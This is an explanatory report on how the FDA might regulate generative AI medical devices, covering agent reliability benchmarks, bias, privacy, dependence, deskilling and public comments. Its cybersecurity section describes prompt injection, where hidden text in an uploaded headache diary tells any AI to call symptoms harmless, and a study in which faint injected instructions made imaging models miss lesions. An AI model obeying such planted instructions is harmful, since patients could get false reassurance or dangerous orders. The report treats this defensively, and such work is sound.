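Self-correction works best when a mistake produces a visible sign. If the ordering system rejects a dose because the unit is missing, the agent can read the error message and try again. Using Monday's outdated potassium result produces no error message. The agent could reread its work and find it consistent, so a useful check would have to query the record again, preferably with fixed software that always selects the newest date.

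A single review at the end takes less work than 20 checks. If a doctor caught 80% of the faulty tasks, the share of tasks with an uncorrected error would fall from 33% to about 7%. She would probably catch fewer if the agent showed her only the finished order, because the order for 60 units looks normal.

Errors are rarely independent, so the 67% figure can be too low. If an agent fails mainly on patients with long, confusing records, its errors will cluster in those patients' tasks, and more of the other tasks will be free of errors. In the extreme case, 2% of tasks would have an error at every step and the other 98% would have none.

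### Results on clinical record tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 language models in January 2025 on 300 short tasks written by two physicians. The simulated record system held data on 100 patients, based on de-identified records from Stanford. Each agent had one attempt at each task and at most eight rounds of interaction with the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall success rate, 69.7%, but it succeeded at 85.3% of the tasks that asked for information and only 54.0% of those that required an action. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at actions, succeeding at 71.3% of those tasks and 52.7% of the information tasks. The potassium task requires both finding information and acting on it, so the overall score is a poor guide to how either model would handle it.

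The test also made actions easier to complete than they would be in a hospital. The software did not carry out the agents' orders but reported each one as successful if the request was in a readable format. The graders later checked what the request contained.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 100 tasks from real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. The tasks covered 21 specialties and took an average of 27 tool calls. An agent might have to gather results from several visits, choose a treatment, order it and write up the plan. The simulated system carried out the orders, and the graders then inspected the record using 670 checkpoints across all the tasks. Fixed code scored some checkpoints, and a language model scored the others partly or wholly.

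GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, Claude Opus 4.7 29%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 19%. The failures were spread across finding data, reasoning about it and acting on it, so no single fix would have prevented most of them. If a task required all 27 calls to succeed, and the calls were independent, a 46% success rate would mean that each call succeeded about 97% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, since an agent can repeat a failed search and some calls matter little.

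Liu and colleagues also ran each task three times, and even the best model succeeded on all three runs for only 28% of the tasks. That figure would have been about 10% (0.46³) if the model had the same 46% chance of success on every task, so it was dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Still, about four in ten of its successes came on tasks that it failed at least once. A hospital that watched one successful demonstration could easily overestimate how reliable such an agent is.

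The later tasks were much longer, so the drop from 70% to 46% does not mean that agents got worse between the two tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since May 2026, which would probably score higher. Both tests used general models in simple software, while a sponsor could build an agent for one task and surround it with fixed checks. The scores also do not measure harm, since an agent can fail a task either by leaving a detail out of a note or by ordering a dangerous dose. The results do show that answering medical questions well is weak evidence of the ability to act on a record. Jiang and colleagues note that models were already scoring near the maximum on the standard question-and-answer tests when the best agent was failing three in ten record tasks.

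### The skills a sponsor would have to show

According to Innolitics, the agentic element of the FDA's proposed benchmarks covers planning within safe limits, recognizing tool errors, and pausing for human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

An agent that plans within safe limits does not take a harmful or unauthorized shortcut to its goal. Suppose the potassium agent finds that the pharmacy has run out of tablets. It could tell the nurse, or order potassium by injection, which is more dangerous if given too fast. A sponsor could test for such shortcuts by making the approved route unavailable and recording what the agent does.

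A sponsor has to cause tool errors to test whether an agent detects them. For example, the test software could accept an order for 40 units but fail to send the confirmation. If the agent ordered again without checking the record for the original order, the patient could receive 80 units. The test by Jiang and colleagues could not have revealed this mistake, because its software confirmed every readable order.

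A human checkpoint belongs before an action becomes hard to undo. A nurse can cancel a potassium order until the pharmacy dispenses it and correct a message until the patient acts on it, but she can't take back a dose the patient has swallowed. One check before the order would prevent most of the harm, whereas approving all 27 calls in a long task could take her as long as doing the work herself. The screen also has to show her the right facts at that check. With both potassium results and their dates in front of her, she could spot the mistake in seconds.

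A sponsor that relies on an agent pausing for human approval would need to test the agent together with the people who approve its work. For example, testers could plant errors in orders and count how many the reviewing nurses catch.

The FDA also asks how chains of related actions should affect acceptance criteria, according to Hall Render. A target for whole tasks is more useful than one for individual steps, because a patient receives the result of the whole chain.

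### Agents outside device law

Many agents used in health care would never face these tests. Hall Render reports that agents for care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices. An agent is more likely to count as a device when it controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action. Jiang and colleagues say agents could schedule follow-up visits and request insurers' approval for treatment, and both uses look mainly administrative.

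One product can take actions on both sides of the boundary. The same agent could order potassium, which is clinically significant, and book the patient's next appointment, which may not be. But a booking can also cause harm if the agent misreads a dangerous result as normal and schedules a visit in three months for a patient who needs one tomorrow.

MedTech Dive describes UpDoc as a company that uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits, but fixed rules calculate the insulin dose in its cleared app. Innolitics thinks an agentic device could reach the market in 2026 through either 510(k) or De Novo if it performed a bounded function under supervision.

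### Whether agents need separate treatment

Covington notes that the FDA acknowledges agents may raise unique risks but does not propose a separate framework for them. There is a good case for not creating one, because the grid already places functions higher when they act with less supervision, and the FDA has authorized automated insulin pumps under the ordinary device rules.

A separate category could also be easy to evade. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raises the same objection to sharp boundaries on the grid. If agents faced much heavier requirements, a company might sell the potassium agent as four small programs that pass results to one another, with the same risk to the patient.

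The main argument for treating these systems separately is that reviewing each function on its own can miss problems that arise when the functions are combined. Looking up a potassium level seems harmless on the grid, and so does sending a message that a clinician's order has gone through. The danger in the example came from passing an old number from step to step without anyone looking at it. Speed makes this worse. If a hospital lab changed a test code overnight, an agent checking 500 patients could repeat the same mistake 500 times before the morning shift arrived.

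This supports extra tests for agents more than a separate legal category. The FDA could require tests of whole tasks, deliberate tool failures and human checkpoints for any device whose features make them necessary, whatever the company calls it. A program that places orders overnight would need nearly all of these tests, but a two-step program that requires a doctor's signature between the steps would need few.

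## Risks raised by earlier FDA papers and by commenters

The FDA had already described all four of the risks it named in August 2026 in its briefing for the November 2024 meeting of its outside advisers. These risks were false outputs, unclear intended use, limited knowledge of foundation models, and models that change. The FDA also discussed bias there, which is not on the 2026 list.

The advisers met again in November 2025 to discuss chatbots that offer therapy. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing for that meeting, summarizes the advice from the 2024 meeting and covers further risks that arise when patients talk to a device over weeks or months.

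| Risk | 2024 briefing | 2025 briefing | 2026 discussion paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| False outputs | Yes | Yes | Named risk |
| Uncertain intended use | Yes | Yes, for chatbots that might treat several conditions | Named risk |
| Limited visibility into foundation models | Yes | Mostly in the advisers' recommendations | Named risk |
| Changing or degrading performance | Yes | Yes | Named risk |
| Bias between patient groups | Yes | Yes | One benchmarking element |
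| Relying too much on the device | A general question about usability | Yes | Part of a benchmarking element and of the risk grid |
| Worsening symptoms, or harm from long-term use | No | Yes | Not a named risk |
| Privacy | Brief mention | Brief mention | Not a named risk |
| Cybersecurity | Brief mention | In the advisers' recommendations | Not a named risk, but one element tests resistance to manipulation |
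| Loss of clinical skill | No | The advisers suggested tracking changes in practice | Not a named risk |
| Agents that carry out several steps | Automation in general | Autonomous treatment | A separate group of questions |

The main addition in 2026 is the group of questions on agents. In 2024, the FDA urged companies to consider whether generative AI was the right technology for a product, since an app that only looks up known drug interactions might be safer without it. That theme is less prominent in 2026, and none of the five groups of questions that Lenz lists is about it.

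The FDA may have left a risk off its list of four because it considers the risk familiar. It introduced the paper as a response to "unique risks", and its existing rules already address many risks common to all software. An omission therefore matters more if generative AI makes the risk worse.

### Unequal performance across patient groups

One of the ten benchmarking elements in the 2026 paper covers this risk by testing for differences between patient groups. The FDA said in 2024 that sponsors might struggle to prevent such differences because foundation models learn from enormous, poorly controlled datasets. A sponsor that builds a device on one of these models may be unable to find or correct the model's biases.

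Predictive models have the same problem. In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays. The models wrongly reported no disease more often in under-served groups, and the gap was larger for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Buyers of the earlier AI devices could seldom check for this because the public summaries rarely gave demographic information.

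Language models can also repeat false beliefs about race that appear in their training text. For *Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four models nine questions, five times each. The questions covered subjects such as kidney function and lung capacity, on which medicine has a history of unfounded racial adjustments. Every model gave some answers that relied on these adjustments. The result illustrates how the harm can arise, but the models are now several generations old, so it is weaker evidence of how common the harm is today.

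Language models are easier to test for bias in one way, because testers can change a single detail of a written case, such as the patient's race, which they can't do with a CT scan. They could give the headache program 500 cases twice, describing the patient as Black in one version and white in the other, and compare the advice. But this method finds only bias that depends on the stated detail. It would miss a program that responds badly to the way one group typically describes pain.

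Finding that kind of gap requires real patients from each group. If the program gives good advice to 97% of native English speakers and 92% of other patients, a study would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing ten groups with one reference group would take about 3,500 people.

Sponsors will also miss groups that nobody thought to list. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objects that the discussion paper does not mention neurodivergent users. The objection is reasonable, particularly for conversational devices. Some autistic people take figurative questions literally or find it hard to rate pain, which could affect what they tell the headache program but would not affect the bleed detector.

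### Privacy

Privacy is not among the four risks, the ten benchmarking elements or the five groups of questions. In 2024, the FDA mentioned it only in passing, alongside ethics and fairness. This is partly because the agency judges whether devices are safe and effective, while other authorities enforce most privacy rules.

Those rules have gaps. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers clinics, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, but generally not companies that sell apps directly to patients. The Federal Trade Commission can act when such a company misleads its customers. In 2023 it ordered the online therapy service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million after accusing it of sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other advertising platforms. BetterHelp's therapists were human, so this risk is not specific to generative AI.

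A conversational device puts more private information at risk. The bleed detector receives a scan, and a hospital can remove the patient's name from it. A woman who tells the headache program about her symptoms might also mention a pregnancy, her drinking, or a husband who hits her. Her message may pass through the computers of the sponsor, the hosting company and the model's developer.

A language model can also reveal its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. A sponsor that trained a model further on its patients' conversations would need to test whether the model could repeat them. The bleed detector cannot reproduce a patient's record because it outputs only a flag.

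Poor privacy can also make a device less safe. A patient who fears that her employer or insurer will see the conversation may not mention her drinking, and the program may then recommend a painkiller that is dangerous for her.

The FDA's monitoring ideas add to the privacy problem. Clinicians who review samples of the headache program's conversations might have to read thousands of them. A sponsor could remove names first, but a detailed account of a patient's illness, job and family can still identify the patient. The American Hospital Association asked in 2025 for AI policies that protect both privacy and patient safety, but in this case the two goals conflict.

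### Cybersecurity

Attackers can target any device that connects to a network. In 2019 Medtronic recalled some older insulin pumps because a person nearby could have connected to them wirelessly and changed the dose. The FDA knew of no confirmed injuries. Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected devices to give the agency a list of each device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. These requirements also cover generative devices, which may explain why the FDA did not list cybersecurity as a separate risk.

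Generative AI adds a weakness, called prompt injection, that such plans may not fix. Suppose the headache program lets patients upload documents, and a woman uploads a headache diary she downloaded from a website. Somebody has hidden an instruction in it, in white letters on a white page, for any AI system to describe the headache as harmless. The program combines the diary with the sponsor's instructions and sends everything to the model as one long text. The model has learned to follow instructions in text, and nothing reliably prevents it from following the hidden one.

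In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tried such attacks on four models that read medical images and found all four vulnerable. Instructions too faint for a person to notice could lead a model to report no lesion on an image that showed one. These experiments show that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has used it to harm a patient.

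An agent would be a more attractive target than a chatbot, because a hidden instruction could make it place an order as well as give a bad answer. The potassium agent reads whatever is in the patient's record, including letters from outside the hospital.

The FDA's proposed test of scope includes attempts to manipulate a device. Testing only hostile messages typed by the user would not be enough, because in prompt injection the user may be the victim. In 2024 recommendations that the FDA summarized a year later, the advisers said a sponsor should describe its device's robustness against cybersecurity threats in its submission. A sponsor can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. If fixed software checks every potassium order against the newest lab result, a hidden instruction can't easily produce a dangerous dose.

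### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

In its 2025 briefing, the FDA asked its advisers about "human susceptibility to AI outputs" and about features that might increase the risks of long-term use, though it did not use the word "dependence". It also warned that a patient's symptoms could get worse while she used a device. Its examples of news reports about positive experiences included an article on people who had married their chatbots.

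Chatbots raise concern partly because they can seem to understand their users. Peter Elkin, who heads the biomedical informatics department at the University at Buffalo, told the 2024 meeting that the technology "seems more humanistic" and so gives an impression of real intelligence, RAPS reported. The committee worried mainly that this would lead people to rely too much on a device's answers. Patients using a device for therapy could also come to rely on its company.

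The best-known experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. However, participants chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may have chatted more.

There is also evidence of benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults either to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Therabot group. Many people get no treatment, and the FDA noted that 57.8 million US adults have a mental illness and often don't receive consistent care.

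A trial that compares a therapy chatbot with a waiting list cannot show whether patients felt better because of the therapy or because something paid attention to them. For this reason, the FDA's 2025 briefing says trials of mental health devices usually compare the device with a sham that is identical except for the treatment. A sham chatbot is hard to design because friendly conversation may relieve loneliness or encourage dependence. A sponsor would also need to follow patients after the chatbot is taken away, since dependence may become visible only then.

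Earlier AI devices carry little of this risk. A patient doesn't talk to the bleed detector and may not know it exists. At the time of the 2025 briefing, the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. None of them used AI, and most required a prescription.

The briefing's central example was a chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA then asked how the advisers' answers would change if the company sold it without a prescription, let it diagnose people by itself, extended it to several conditions, or offered it to children. Each change would make it less likely that anyone noticed a patient withdrawing from other people. The 2026 paper's tests of repeated runs and long conversations would not detect this withdrawal, because a device can answer every message well while a patient uses it as a substitute for friends.

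### Loss of clinical skill

The clearest evidence of skill loss comes from predictive AI. Some hospitals use software that highlights possible polyps (growths) on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without such software at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

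Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of six percentage points in samples of this size. But the researchers did not assign doctors to use the software, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed. The finding also concerns experienced doctors after a few months, so it provides little evidence about students who train with AI from the start.

Generative devices could affect more skills because they can do more of the work. A doctor who uses a polyp detector still has to guide the instrument and decide what to remove, but one who signs AI-written assessments all day may get little practice at taking a history or weighing possible diagnoses. No comparable study has established how large this effect is.

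Skill loss matters to the FDA's proposals because they often rely on a clinician to catch errors. For example, if a device makes 100 errors a month and clinicians correct 80, the other 20 reach patients. If the device still makes 100 errors a month two years later, but the clinicians are out of practice and correct only 60, then 40 reach patients. Twice as many errors now reach patients, but logged corrections have fallen by 25%, which looks like an improvement in the device.

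The FDA's summary of the 2024 recommendations includes tracking both clinicians' corrections and changes in clinical practice. The example shows why tracking corrections is not enough. A sponsor would also need independent experts to check some of the outputs that clinicians accepted. Hospitals and medical schools would be responsible for maintaining clinicians' skills, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

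### Chatbots outside device law

These risks can also arise in products that the FDA does not review. The agency's authority over a product depends on the product's intended use. In 2024, the FDA divided generative products into three groups, which the table illustrates with products for people with headaches.

| Product | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A simulator that trains medical students to interview headache patients | Not a device |
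| A program that schedules a headache clinic's appointments | Not a device |
| An app that reminds migraine patients to take their tablets | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| A program that tells a patient what is causing her headache and how to treat it | A device that the FDA would review |

General chatbots fit poorly into this scheme. A chatbot can do everything the last product does, but its developer sells it for writing emails, coding and many other tasks. The FDA wrote that foundation models are generally not intended for use as devices. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) also says the agency does not typically regulate general wellness information.

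The definition of intended use might give the FDA some room to act. According to the glossary of the FDA's 2024 briefing, people's use of a product for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises may show the company's intent, if the company knows about that use. Chatbot developers know that people ask about their health, and OpenAI has launched a feature for such questions. This is a weak argument for treating an all-purpose chatbot as a medical device, because the same reasoning could apply to search engines. The argument becomes stronger as a company designs and promotes a product for particular medical decisions.

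According to the FDA, tens of thousands of apps monitor or support mental health, and most are consumer wellness products that the agency has not reviewed. It acknowledged that users may not know whether their app has been reviewed. A lonely teenager could become as attached to an unreviewed companion chatbot as to a reviewed therapy chatbot, but only the therapy chatbot's maker would have to show the FDA evidence of safety.

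This gap complicates the case for strict rules. Suppose 100,000 people with headaches ask a general chatbot that gives bad advice 5% of the time, while a device that gives bad advice 3% of the time waits another year for authorization. The delay would mean 2,000 more cases of bad advice. But if the FDA authorized a rushed device that turned out to be wrong 6% of the time, patients would get worse advice than before and might trust it more because a government agency had reviewed it. The FDA can't know which situation it faces until the sponsor has tested the device, so the popularity of general chatbots is a reason to test faster, not to test less.

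### What commenters asked for

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS. They came from patients, healthcare providers and medical technology companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The number of comments is a poor measure of support for any position, since a single letter may represent one patient or thousands of hospitals.

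Doctors and hospitals broadly accept regulation but do not want to be responsible for a product's faults. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association submitted its recommendations on 19 October. The association had asked for risk-based monitoring standards the year before. Vaidya reports that provider groups as a whole want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance.

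Device makers have put more emphasis on using existing rules, as AdvaMed did in the dispute Al-Faruque reported after the 2024 meeting. The views of foundation model developers are less clearly represented. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose letter drew partly on those views, also asked the FDA not to let the use of generative AI alone determine whether a function is a device.

Among patients and their advocates, Ruttenberg objected that some people would be left out of testing. Patients who commented on the 2025 monitoring request had wanted stronger reporting after launch. These positions are compatible because a group missing from premarket tests has the most to gain from later reports.

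The sharpest conflict is over accountability. According to RAPS, some of the FDA's advisers argued in 2024 that responsibility might lie with manufacturers or with the health systems that use the devices, while others doubted that the agency should be involved. Elkin thought local governance was probably more important than national governance because values differ from place to place. The committee eventually described oversight as a responsibility shared by regulators, manufacturers, health systems and clinicians.

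Provider groups are right that a clinic cannot find a defect in a foundation model on its own. If the headache program's model starts to miss arteritis after an update, the doctor who recommended the program could not reasonably be expected to know. But developers cannot fully control how a hospital uses a program. It might use a program for adults in its children's ward, or give a doctor 30 seconds to check each output. Shared responsibility is sensible only if somebody writes down who must do what, because otherwise each party can assume another is checking.

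The FDA has so far announced only plans for guidance. In September a spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the feedback would "inform the development of future guidance". In early November, after the comment period had closed, Reuter's article still described the agency as planning to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices.
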